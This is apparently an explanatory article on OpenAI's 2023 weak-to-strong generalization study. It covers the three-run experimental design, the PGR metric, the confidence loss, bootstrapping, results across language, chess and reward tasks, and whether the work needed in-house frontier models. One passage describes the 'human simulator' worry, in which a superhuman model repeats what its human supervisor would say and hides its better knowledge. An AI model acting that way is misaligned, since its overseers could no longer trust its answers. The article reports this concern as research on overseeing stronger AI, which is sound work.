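# Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Did OpenAI's 2023 Study Need In-House Frontier Models?

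## How the weak-to-strong experiment works

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model trains on a less capable model's answers and becomes more accurate than that model. The name comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper that twelve OpenAI researchers released in December 2023. OpenAI announced it in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) as the first paper from its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

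Developers steer today's assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works when the raters can tell good output from bad. If a future system writes a million lines of intricate code, no rater will be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run. People would then be weak supervisors of a strong system. Nobody in 2023 had such a system to experiment on, so the OpenAI team used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They used tasks with known correct answers so that they could measure how much worse the large model performed because of the poor supervision.

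A language model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict text from a very large collection. The result is a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on one task. Both processes adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose parameters have been published, so anyone can download and fine-tune it. Only the developer has access to the parameters of an in-house model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

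The conference version, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. OpenAI had announced the team in July 2023, promising it 20% of the computing power the company had secured, and disbanded it in May 2024 after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen unnamed sources who said the team never received anything near that share. Three more of the paper's authors, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, had left by August 2024, according to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*. Kirchner and Leike later worked on the same problem at the rival company Anthropic, with Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

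### Three training runs

Burns and colleagues converted 22 public language datasets into yes-or-no questions. In a science dataset, for example, the model sees a question with a proposed answer and must say whether the answer is right. Each dataset has equal numbers of right and wrong cases, so guessing scores 50%. They then split each dataset in half, keeping related items, such as two questions about the same passage, in the same half, and set aside a separate test set.

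The first run produces the weak supervisor. The researchers fine-tune a small base model on the first half of the data with the correct labels, then have it answer the second half. Its answers become the weak labels. These labels are "soft", meaning they are probabilities. For example, if the supervisor gives a proposed answer a 0.8 chance of being right, the next run uses 0.8 as the label. The supervisor labels only the second half because it has already seen the answers to the first, and its labels there would overstate its real ability.

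In the second run, a large base model, called the strong student, trains on that second half with the supervisor's probabilities as its targets. This run uses no ground-truth labels, even to decide when to stop. For the language tasks, the researchers stopped training based on how well the student matched its supervisor on a validation set. The paper calls this run naive fine-tuning when it uses only the ordinary training loss.

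The third run trains the same large base model on correct labels. Its score, called the strong ceiling, is the standard against which the student's score is compared. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) specifies that the ceiling model trains on the same examples as the student, the second half of the data, with only the labels changed. Any difference between the two scores then comes from the quality of the labels. All three models are scored on the same test against the correct answers.

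The same design can be used for other kinds of tasks with small changes. For chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 to train the student and 5,000 for testing. Each weak label was the single move the supervisor rated most likely. For reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, they split OpenAI's comparison data in half as before.

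### Performance gap recovered

The three scores combine into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60% on the test, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

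PGR is sensitive to small errors when the gap G between the ceiling and the supervisor is small. If the invented scores were 88% for the supervisor, 89% for the student and 90% for the ceiling, PGR would again be 0.5, but a one-point change in the student's score would move it to 0 or 1. In the first example, the same change moves it by 0.03. In general, a small error e shifts PGR by e/G if it is in the student's score, by (1 − PGR) × e/G if it is in the supervisor's, and by PGR × e/G if it is in the ceiling. An accuracy near 90% on 1,000 test questions has a standard error of about one point from chance alone, so PGR is almost uninformative when the gap is two points.

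*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports results that show the same arithmetic with a comfortably large gap. A student built on a model with about eight billion parameters reached an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The uncertainty in PGR is almost five times the uncertainty in accuracy, which is what a gap of about 0.21 implies. If the gap had been 0.02, the same uncertainty in accuracy would have produced an uncertainty of 0.45 in PGR.

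PGR can also mislead when the "ceiling" scores below the supervisor, because its denominator is then negative. If the supervisor scores 80% and the ceiling 79%, a student that scores 78% is worse than both but has a PGR of 2.

Researchers have dealt with small performance gaps in several ways. EleutherAI, a research group that ran the experiment on open-weight models, dropped four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1 on its measure, leaving almost no gap to recover. Wen and colleagues chose their pair of models partly because of the large gap between them. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues reported the median PGR across datasets, which keeps one dataset with a tiny gap from dominating the result.

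The ceiling in PGR is the score of one particular fine-tuning run, and a student can exceed it. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore describes PGR as only "usually" between 0 and 1. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), students trained with one method scored on average 0.11 points above their ceiling when the test resembled the training data. That paper reports the distance to the ceiling in points, which are easy to interpret even when the performance gap is small.

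PGR can also fall when the student's accuracy stays the same. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student 75%, PGR is 0.75 with a ceiling of 80% but 0.5 with a ceiling of 90%. A larger student model usually has a higher ceiling, so a curve of PGR against model size combines changes in the student's accuracy with changes in the ceiling. Readers need the raw accuracies to separate the two.

PGR does not measure whether the weak labels were worth using at all. Someone who has a small set of correct labels could fine-tune the strong model on those directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* adds a second ratio to test this, the error of a strong model trained on the small correct set divided by the error of the weak-to-strong student. A ratio below 1 means that training directly on the correct labels produced a more accurate model than training on the weak ones.

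PGR can be computed only in the experimental analogy, because it requires correct answers, which people would lack when supervising a system beyond their understanding.

### Why a student might beat its teacher, and why it might not

On its face, the second run should fail, because the training loss rewards the student for matching the supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that fit the weak labels perfectly would copy the supervisor exactly, and PGR would be zero.

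"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" predicts that the student can outperform its supervisor because pretraining has already given it most of the ability it needs. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably represents somewhere in its parameters whether a piece of code does what the user asked. Under this elicitation hypothesis, the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task calls for, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough for that. EleutherAI offers a statistical explanation: the weak labels fit the supervisor's rules of thumb better than they fit the truth, but the student starts with a strong bias towards the truth, which a limited amount of training does not overcome.

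The more pessimistic imitation hypothesis is that a strong model may learn to predict how its supervisor would answer and give that answer. Earlier theoretical work on alignment raised the same worry about human supervisors. It described a "human simulator", a superhuman model trained on human judgements that outputs what a human would say without revealing its better knowledge.

Which of the two wins depends heavily on what the errors look like, as Burns and colleagues showed with artificial supervisors. In one test, they took a mid-sized model's internal representation of science questions, a long list of numbers per question, and trained simple linear classifiers on it. The weak supervisors used only the first few numbers in the list. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on them. The team then made labels of the same accuracy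 by flipping correct labels at random. Trained on these, the student was much more accurate than its labels. Random errors have no pattern to learn. If a quarter of the labels on a certain kind of question are wrong by chance, the other three quarters are still correct, and the student learns to follow the majority.

In a second test, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding a sentence with the supervisor's verdict to every question. The student could then score perfectly in training by copying that verdict. Average PGR under naive fine-tuning dropped to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the unaltered tasks. The strong model was the same, and presumably so was its knowledge, but copying gave it an easier way to reach a low loss.

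PGR therefore describes a pair of models. It depends on what the student knows and on how easily that student can learn that supervisor's mistakes, so a different pair may behave differently on the same data. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" lists the ease of learning those mistakes among the weak points of its analogy. Its strong models had no special training in predicting small models, whereas a future system will have read an enormous amount of human writing and may find human errors very easy to predict. The paper adds that the abilities it tested may have been too easy to elicit, since material much like the test tasks probably occurs in the pretraining text. Both limitations suggest that the measured PGRs may overstate how well the method works.

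### What "GPT-2-level" means

The supervisor in the study's GPT-4 experiment was a small, unreleased relative of GPT-4, though it is commonly described as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Even *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theory paper from 2024, names GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the experiment's weak and strong models. In their first footnote, Burns and colleagues state that all their language models have GPT-4's general architecture and were pretrained on the same data, and that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are not among them. "GPT-2-level" roughly describes the supervisor's ability. The headline result, that a GPT-4 student under such supervision came close to "GPT-3.5-level" performance on language tasks, uses the same kind of shorthand.

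This slip could mislead readers about who could have run the study. OpenAI published GPT-2's parameters in 2019, so a reader who takes the description literally will wrongly conclude that one of the two models was public. The slip also obscures the reason for using a single model family, which keeps the architecture and pretraining data fixed while mainly scale changes. GPT-2 and GPT-4 come from different years and learned from different text, so a gap between them could have many causes.

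The largest model in the study used ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. EleutherAI uses a rule of thumb that developers increase training text in proportion to parameters. Compute then grows with the square of the parameter count, so the largest model would have roughly 3,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The paper's plots show each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. To place its own pair of models on those plots, EleutherAI had to assume a size for GPT-4, and chose about two trillion parameters. OpenAI released code for the experiment and wrote that any pair of weak and strong models would work, but it did not release the models behind the published curves.

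## What OpenAI found with the GPT-4 family

The curves Burns and colleagues reported in 2023 cover three kinds of task, and the results differ too much between them for one number to summarise the study. The supervisors were trained with between one ten-millionth and one tenth of GPT-4's compute, and the students went up to GPT-4 itself, so most findings are trends over many pairs of models. Some of these trends already appear among the small models, while others appear only when the student is at or near the size of GPT-4.

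### Naive fine-tuning on three tasks

With the ordinary training loss, PGR was positive for almost every pair of supervisor and student on all three tasks. The task affected both how large the student's advantage was and whether it grew or shrank with model size.

The 22 language datasets gave the best results. Median PGR was above 0.2 even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. It rose with both supervisor size and student size, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. The rise with student size is impressive because larger students have higher ceilings, which lowers PGR unless their accuracy under weak supervision rises too.

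The paper is not entirely consistent about the size of the effect when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4, its most famous pair. The introduction puts naive PGR for this pair at about half, while the results section gives about 0.25 for the smallest supervisor with the largest student. The two figures are compatible if the "GPT-2-level" supervisor was larger than the smallest one, but the paper does not define "GPT-2-level" exactly. Outsiders cannot resolve this dataset by dataset either, because the plots replace the datasets' names with numbers in random order for confidentiality.

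On chess puzzles, by contrast, PGR for any given supervisor fell as the student grew, because the student's accuracy did not keep up with the rising ceiling. Students of the smallest supervisors had a PGR close to zero, and their accuracy hardly changed as they got larger. With a larger supervisor and a small gap between supervisor and student, PGR could exceed 0.4. The accuracy curves bent enough that Burns and colleagues suggested the larger students might be getting less accurate in absolute terms.

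PGR understates the problem on chess. GPT-4's pretraining text included records of games between players rated 1800 or higher on the Elo scale of playing strength. A model could therefore often find a good move without fine-tuning, by continuing the record of the game. In some cases, fine-tuning on a much weaker supervisor's labels made the student solve fewer puzzles than it had before. Its PGR could still be positive, because PGR compares the student only with its supervisor.

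Naive fine-tuning did worst on ChatGPT reward modelling, the task closest to the problem that motivated the study. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2, even when supervisor and student were close in size. In the conference version, Burns and colleagues plot accuracies on this task between 60% and 72%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is therefore at most 12 points, and a PGR of 0.1 is a gain of about one point. Half a point of measurement error would change PGR by at least 0.04. Small differences between supervisor-student pairs therefore mean little, but noise is much less likely to explain why PGR was low across many pairs.

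The amount of training also differed between the tasks, which makes them harder to compare. The language students made up to two passes over their data and stopped early based on the weak labels. The reward students made one pass and the chess students five, without early stopping. This could matter a lot, because a student that trains for longer has more chance to learn its supervisor's mistakes. On the reward task, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first pass. These students had seen each example at most once, so they were learning the general pattern of the supervisor's errors rather than memorising particular examples, as happens in ordinary overfitting. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), likewise concludes from its error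 bounds that the strong model should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

To measure how much this overfitting lowered PGR, Burns and colleagues "cheated" by using the correct answers to choose when to stop training. This raised PGR by about 0.05 on the reward task. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by 0.10 compared with the method they actually used, which stops according to the weak labels. Training length therefore explains only a little of the poor result on reward modelling, because raising its PGR from 0.1 to about 0.15 still leaves it far below the best language results. The paper lists the difference between the two tasks as an open question. It doesn't report this check for chess, where the students trained longest.

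### The confidence loss

The study's best-known result comes from a change to the training loss. The confidence loss adds a second term that rewards the student for keeping to its own prediction, even where the weak label differs:

L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is a question with a proposed answer, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is right, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which penalises the student for moving away from the target, its second argument. f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's rounded prediction counts.

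The threshold is the median of the student's predictions in the current batch, the 32 examples that the model processes in one training step. Half of each batch therefore rounds to "right" and half to "wrong", which fits datasets split equally between the two. Without this rule, a student with a slight lean towards "right" could round nearly everything to 1 and then train itself further in that direction. Burns and colleagues found that the balancing made little difference for most pairs and datasets but helped significantly in a few. Because of the balancing, they consider the method practical only for tasks with few possible answers, which rules out the chess puzzles and most writing.

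The weight α rises linearly from zero over the first 20% of training, so the student starts by learning the task from the supervisor's labels alone, before its own predictions begin to count. The final value of α was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The loss is equivalent to ordinary training on a blended label, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.1 chance of being right, while the student rates it above the threshold, which counts as 1. With a weight α of 0.5, the blended label is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, which slightly favors the student's view. With α at 0.75, it is 0.775. If the supervisor is certain that the answer is wrong, the label falls to 0.5 at the lower weight, which cancels out the student's view, but only to 0.75 at the higher weight, which still favors it.

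On the language tasks, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for the smaller students, but far better when the student was much larger than its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many datasets the student recovered almost all of its ability, even with the smallest supervisors. The method helped little or did harm when the two models were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels.

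This is the clearest case in the study of a method that works only at scale. That is to be expected, because rewarding a model for confidence in its own predictions helps when the model is much more capable than its teacher. But the largest students also used a higher α, which could explain part of their improvement, and the published curves do not separate this effect from that of greater capability.

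In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that the resulting model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, a slightly weaker claim than the abstract's "close to GPT-3.5-level". They also wrote that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. When EleutherAI later compared several modifications on open models, only a version of this loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

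The confidence loss reduced overfitting. For large gaps on the language tasks, cheating by using ground-truth labels to choose when to stop training raised PGR by about 0.15 under naive fine-tuning, but by only about 0.05 with the confidence loss. The team also tried general-purpose ways of restraining a model during training, including stronger penalties on large parameters, randomly switching off parts of the network, restricting how far the parameters could move, averaging the parameters over the course of training and adding random noise to the labels. None of these improved on naive fine-tuning. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70 to 80%. Burns and colleagues caution that they did not tune these alternatives well. Still, the results suggest that restraining the student is not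 enough, and that it matters which labels the student is free to contradict.

### Bootstrapping and generative fine-tuning

On chess, PGR was decent when the gap between supervisor and student was small but almost zero when it was large, so the researchers tried crossing the large gap in stages. In this method, called bootstrapping, the supervisor labels data to train a somewhat larger model, which then labels new data for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Alignment researchers had proposed the same idea years earlier for superhuman systems, suggesting that people align a slightly superhuman model and use it to align a smarter one. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes and a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for every step, so each experiment required four sizes of model.

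Bootstrapping improved PGR, especially for larger students. Accuracy kept rising as the gap between supervisor and student widened, whereas it levelled off under naive fine-tuning. As an invented example, suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and the next three models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If every step has a PGR of 0.4, the three students score 28%, 41% and 56%. The last score is a PGR of 0.61 measured from the original supervisor to the largest model's ceiling. A single jump with a PGR near zero would have left the final student close to 20%.

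In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling, although the same arithmetic predicts a benefit on any task where PGR does not fall from step to step, even if PGR does not depend on the size of the gap. Burns and colleagues conjecture that bootstrapping helps only where naive PGR shrinks as the gap grows, which happened only in chess. It may also matter that the intermediate students have already learned some of the original supervisor's mistakes, so their labels may be worse for training than those of an equally accurate model that learned from correct answers.

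The researchers used a different remedy for reward modelling. They suspected that a base model might not have a readily usable representation of which reply a person would prefer, so they first fine-tuned it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations. This stage, called generative fine-tuning, used good and bad replies alike and ignored the human ratings. They then trained the model on the weak preference labels as before.

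Generative fine-tuning raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The ceiling models received the same fine-tuning, so the gain is measured against a higher ceiling. With the cheating form of early stopping added, PGR reached about 0.3 to 0.4, comparable to the naive results on the other two tasks. But the accuracy gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is so small on this task that a PGR gain of 0.2 equals about two percentage points. Some of the replies used for fine-tuning may also have come from people or stronger models, in which case the student saw better behaviour than its supervisor could have shown it.

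These generative fine-tuning results do not include GPT-4. The students in the plots used at most about one hundredth of GPT-4's training compute, and the reward-modelling part of the paper's main chart shows a "3.5-level" student. The obstacle for outsiders is the data, a proprietary mixture of the datasets OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

Generative fine-tuning is based on the idea that a task is easier to draw out of a model when the model already represents it clearly. Two further experiments on language tasks support this. In one, the researchers put five labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, using seven of the datasets. Most model sizes did poorly, but with correct labels the largest models came close to fully fine-tuned ones on many tasks. Accuracy was lower when the weak supervisor labelled the examples, but the largest students still matched or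 beat naive fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than either method. A model can learn very little from five examples, so the largest models could presumably do these tasks already.

The other experiment used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal representations. With correct labels, a probe on the base model averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. Fine-tuning on the weak labels, despite their errors, had made the correct answers easier to extract. This fits the elicitation hypothesis, although the probe still needed correct labels for training.

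### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured how much the students imitated their supervisors by counting how often the two gave the same answer on test questions. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student agrees with it on those 70%. Agreement of 80% would mean that the student shares at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Across all three tasks and all model sizes, agreement under naive fine-tuning was high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy.

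Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones. This surprised the researchers, since a larger network can fit more complicated patterns and should be better able to reproduce another model's mistakes. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

For yes-or-no questions, though, this partly restates the accuracy result. When the supervisor is wrong, any student that gives a different answer is right, so copying fewer mistakes means getting more of these questions right. In chess, the two can differ, because a student can avoid its supervisor's bad move by playing a different bad move. Agreement also fell as chess students got larger, but PGR fell too, so the larger students imitated less without getting any closer to their ceilings.

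The confidence loss significantly reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor, mostly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few of the cases where the loss worked best, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor's labels it had trained on.

The researchers also compared more kinds of artificial error on three datasets. They flipped enough correct labels to match the error rate of a real weak supervisor. One version flipped labels at random, and others flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, or the questions on which the ceiling model's confidence was highest or lowest. PGR varied widely between these versions even though the labels were equally accurate. A student learns a simple rule such as "long questions have the opposite label" much faster than it learns a real model's errors.

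A weak supervisor may also be right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones. To isolate this kind of error, the team trained models only on easy examples, with correct labels. In chess, models trained on easy puzzles improved on average, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. So even when the labels are all correct, training only on easy problems can limit a student's performance on hard ones, and the size of this effect depends on the task.

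The confidence loss also failed when every question included the supervisor's verdict, the change that cut naive PGR to 0.002. Its average PGR was 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. Several datasets did show a real improvement over naive fine-tuning, but the average is indistinguishable from zero. The confidence loss, the study's most successful method, depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy, which may not be true of human supervisors' errors.

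### Two differences from the real problem

One of the two limitations that Burns and colleagues name is imitation saliency, meaning that a future model may find human errors easier to copy than the students found those of small models. This undermines one of the paper's most hopeful trends, that larger students copy their supervisors less, because the trend might reverse in a model with extensive practice at predicting its supervisor. Testing a still larger student from the same family would not settle the question, because it would also lack that practice. Testing a different kind of supervisor might, and Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether the results look similar when young schoolchildren supervise the strongest available models.

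The other limitation is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining data probably included examples of people doing the language tasks, for instance in online forums. Models could not learn a superhuman ability from such examples, since no person has it. They might acquire it through reinforcement learning instead, and it could then be much harder to draw out with weak labels. The researchers also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, the strong prompting results for the largest models are an especially poor guide to how well prompting will work on future models.

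The chess results fit this concern, though they are weak evidence for it. The pretraining text contained moves by decent players, while solving the puzzles requires the best move, so the models had less direct exposure to the right answers. PGR on chess was also worse for large students. But chess differed from the language tasks in many other ways, including the number of possible answers and the amount of training. The team tested the concern more directly with image models that had seen no labels during pretraining, and those students still outperformed their supervisor.

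The table groups the 2023 study's main findings by what a researcher would need to observe them. Some findings in the second group are trends, so observing them requires a range of model sizes as well as one large student.

| What it takes to see the finding | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Any size | All three | Students outperformed their supervisors under naive fine-tuning for almost every pair |
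| Any size | All three | Naive students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes |
| Any size | Language | With equally accurate labels, PGR depended heavily on which labels were wrong |
| Large students or large gaps | Language | Naive PGR rose with student size, often to above 0.5 |
| Large students or large gaps | Language | The confidence loss raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for small students |
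| Large students or large gaps | Language | With the supervisor's verdict in the question, the confidence loss gave a PGR of 0.046 instead of about 0.8 |
| Large students or large gaps | Language | Five weakly labelled examples in a prompt matched or beat naive fine-tuning |
| Large students or large gaps | Chess | Naive PGR fell as the student grew |
| Large students or large gaps | Chess | Bootstrapping through two intermediate sizes improved PGR, most of all for larger students |
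| Large students or large gaps | All three | Larger students agreed less with their supervisors |
| Private data | Reward modelling | Naive PGR was about 0.1 and rarely above 0.2 |
| Private data | Reward modelling | Generative fine-tuning added 0.1 to 0.2 to PGR, with students of up to about a hundredth of GPT-4's compute |
| Private data | Reward modelling | Neither the confidence loss nor bootstrapping helped |

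## The case that in-house frontier models were necessary

Nine months before OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) made a general argument that safety researchers need to experiment on frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Anthropic concedes that small models might in principle be good enough, but doubts it because large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow. The most serious dangers may arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as debate, in which models argue with each other to help a judge, work only on large models. Researchers also need to know how a method changes with scale, because they want to use it on future models. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

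Anthropic acknowledges that safety research requiring frontier models could speed up the release of dangerous technology. In *The Checklist*, an essay about what success at AI safety would involve, Anthropic's Sam Bowman writes that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it trains frontier models and cites the need for this kind of research as a major reason it exists. The argument therefore needs careful checking, though Anthropic's interest is not grounds for rejecting it.

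No author seems to have argued that the weak-to-strong study needed in-house frontier models. Burns and colleagues took the opposite position, listing among the advantages of their setup that it needs no expensive state-of-the-art model. The case for necessity therefore has to be built from the evidence in their paper, and it has four premises: the question required a large gap in ability within one model family, some findings appear only with the largest students, the methods require access to a model's parameters, and outsiders had no comparable base model in December 2023.

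### A large gap within one family

Burns and colleagues compare the gap in ability they had in mind to a third-grader teaching a twelfth-grader. An experiment with two models of similar ability would reveal little about such a gap. In a 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues put the GPT-2-level supervisor at about 62% accuracy on the language tasks and GPT-4 at about 90% when both train on correct labels. A gap of 28 points also means that small errors in the scores have fairly little effect on PGR.

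With a single model family, OpenAI could vary the sizes of the supervisor and the student separately while holding architecture and pretraining data fixed. The team used this setup to find that PGR rises with student size on language tasks but falls in chess. Only a developer that had already pretrained a long series of models on the same text could make these comparisons over seven orders of magnitude of compute.

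But a public model family with several sizes also isolates the effect of size, though over a shorter range. The paper's image experiment also shows that the basic effect doesn't require models from one family. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label 40,000 images. They then used those labels to train the students, which were simple classifiers that took as input the internal representations of two DINO models. The DINO models had learned from images without labels.

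| Model | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (supervisor) | – | 56.6% | – |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students beat a supervisor with a different architecture and a different kind of training. The ViT student has higher accuracy and lower PGR than the ResNet student, but because the two differ in architecture as well as ability, we can't tell from the table whether the larger gap between supervisor and student caused the drop in PGR. Researchers therefore need a single model family to measure trends with size, but they need an in-house one only if no public family covers the range they care about.

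### Findings that depend on the largest students

The confidence loss is the best evidence for this premise, because it did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning on small students and far better on the largest ones. A team with only small models might well have tried it, seen no benefit and dropped it. EleutherAI found little effect from the loss with a supervisor of about 0.5 billion parameters and a student of about eight billion, and pointed out that OpenAI's own curves also show little effect at roughly those sizes. The two results are consistent, but without the GPT-4 result, EleutherAI would have had much less reason to try the loss again on larger models. Anthropic describes this situation, where a safety method has to be tested on a large model before anyone can tell whether it works.

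Burns and colleagues also used GPT-4 to check whether their methods worked beyond the models they were tuned on. They measured their student models against the correct answers many times during development, so their methods could have suited those particular models and datasets by luck. To guard against this, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets throughout the project, and tuned their methods only on smaller models. The confidence loss's success on GPT-4 is more convincing because they had not tuned it on that model.

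The same precaution is evidence that the team did not need GPT-4 to devise the methods. The team also used linear probes, which train much faster than full models, to get its first positive results for the confidence loss and bootstrapping. It needed GPT-4 to find out how well the loss works on GPT-4, but not to devise or refine the loss. This does not prove that public models would have been enough for the development work, since the smaller models also came from OpenAI's private family and the paper does not give their parameter counts.

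Anyone who has a large enough model can also test a finding that depends on size, no matter who trained the model. The dependence on size limits what we can learn from GPT-4, because if a method's effect can change from slightly harmful to very helpful between a small model and GPT-4, it could change again between GPT-4 and a much stronger model. Burns and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reliably extrapolate over many orders of magnitude, and they recommend checking old findings again as models change. The dependence on size is therefore a better argument for repeating the experiment on each new generation of models than for the necessity of any single study.

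### Access to the parameters

Companies that keep a model's parameters private may still offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads example prompts with the desired replies, and the company trains a copy of the model on them with its standard loss. The customer can then use the new model without seeing its parameters.

Some of OpenAI's experiments could in principle run on such a service. The chess students learned to produce a move as text, and bootstrapping repeats ordinary training with several models. But for the language tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced each model's final layer with one that has only two outputs, and trained it on the supervisor's probabilities. The linear probes needed the model's internal representations. The confidence loss needed control of the training process, because at every step the program had to read the student's current predictions, find their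 median and use the result to change the labels.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, which used small open models as supervisors and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, as students. In one task, the supervisors answered questions in the style of a pirate, and the student was supposed to learn the style but not the supervisors' factual errors. The researchers' funding included a gift from OpenAI, but they had no access to the OpenAI models' parameters and so could not implement the confidence loss. Instead, they included each training question twice, once with the supervisor's answer and once with the strong model's own answer.

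For yes-or-no questions, doubling the data is close to a special case of the confidence loss. Write f for the student's prediction, f_w for the weak label and f̂ for the strong model's own answer. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target,

CE(f, f_w) + CE(f, f̂) = 2 · CE(f, ½ f_w + ½ f̂)

The right-hand side is the confidence loss with the weight α fixed at 0.5, apart from a factor of 2. Training on three copies of the strong model's answer for each copy of the supervisor's would imitate the weight of 0.75 that OpenAI used for its largest students. But the strong model has to write its answers before training starts, so they cannot improve as it learns the task. The substitute also lacks the gradual increase in α and the median threshold, and it resembles the confidence loss even less when the answers are long written ones.

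Somerstep and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the students' replies from 1 to 10 for content and for style. These are the scores for GPT-4o mini on a 100-question version of TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, averaged over the four supervisors:

| Method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled data | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Refinement is the team's own method. The strong model sees some of the supervisor's answers in its prompt, writes new answers to the remaining questions, and then trains on those new answers. This needs only prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, so it can be done without access to the model's parameters.

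Training on the doubled data gave poor results on style, but this is weak evidence about OpenAI's confidence loss, which has not been tested on these two students. Half of the training answers came from a strong model that had not been told to talk like a pirate, so they trained the student to keep its usual style. GPT-4o mini is also a chat model with a settled way of answering, whereas OpenAI's students were base models.

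The bootstrapping scores also show how hard it is to interpret pairs from different families. Using Google's Gemma, with about two billion parameters, as the supervisor led to a content score of 5.3, while using Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model led to 3.1. The larger supervisor produced the worse student, but the two come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

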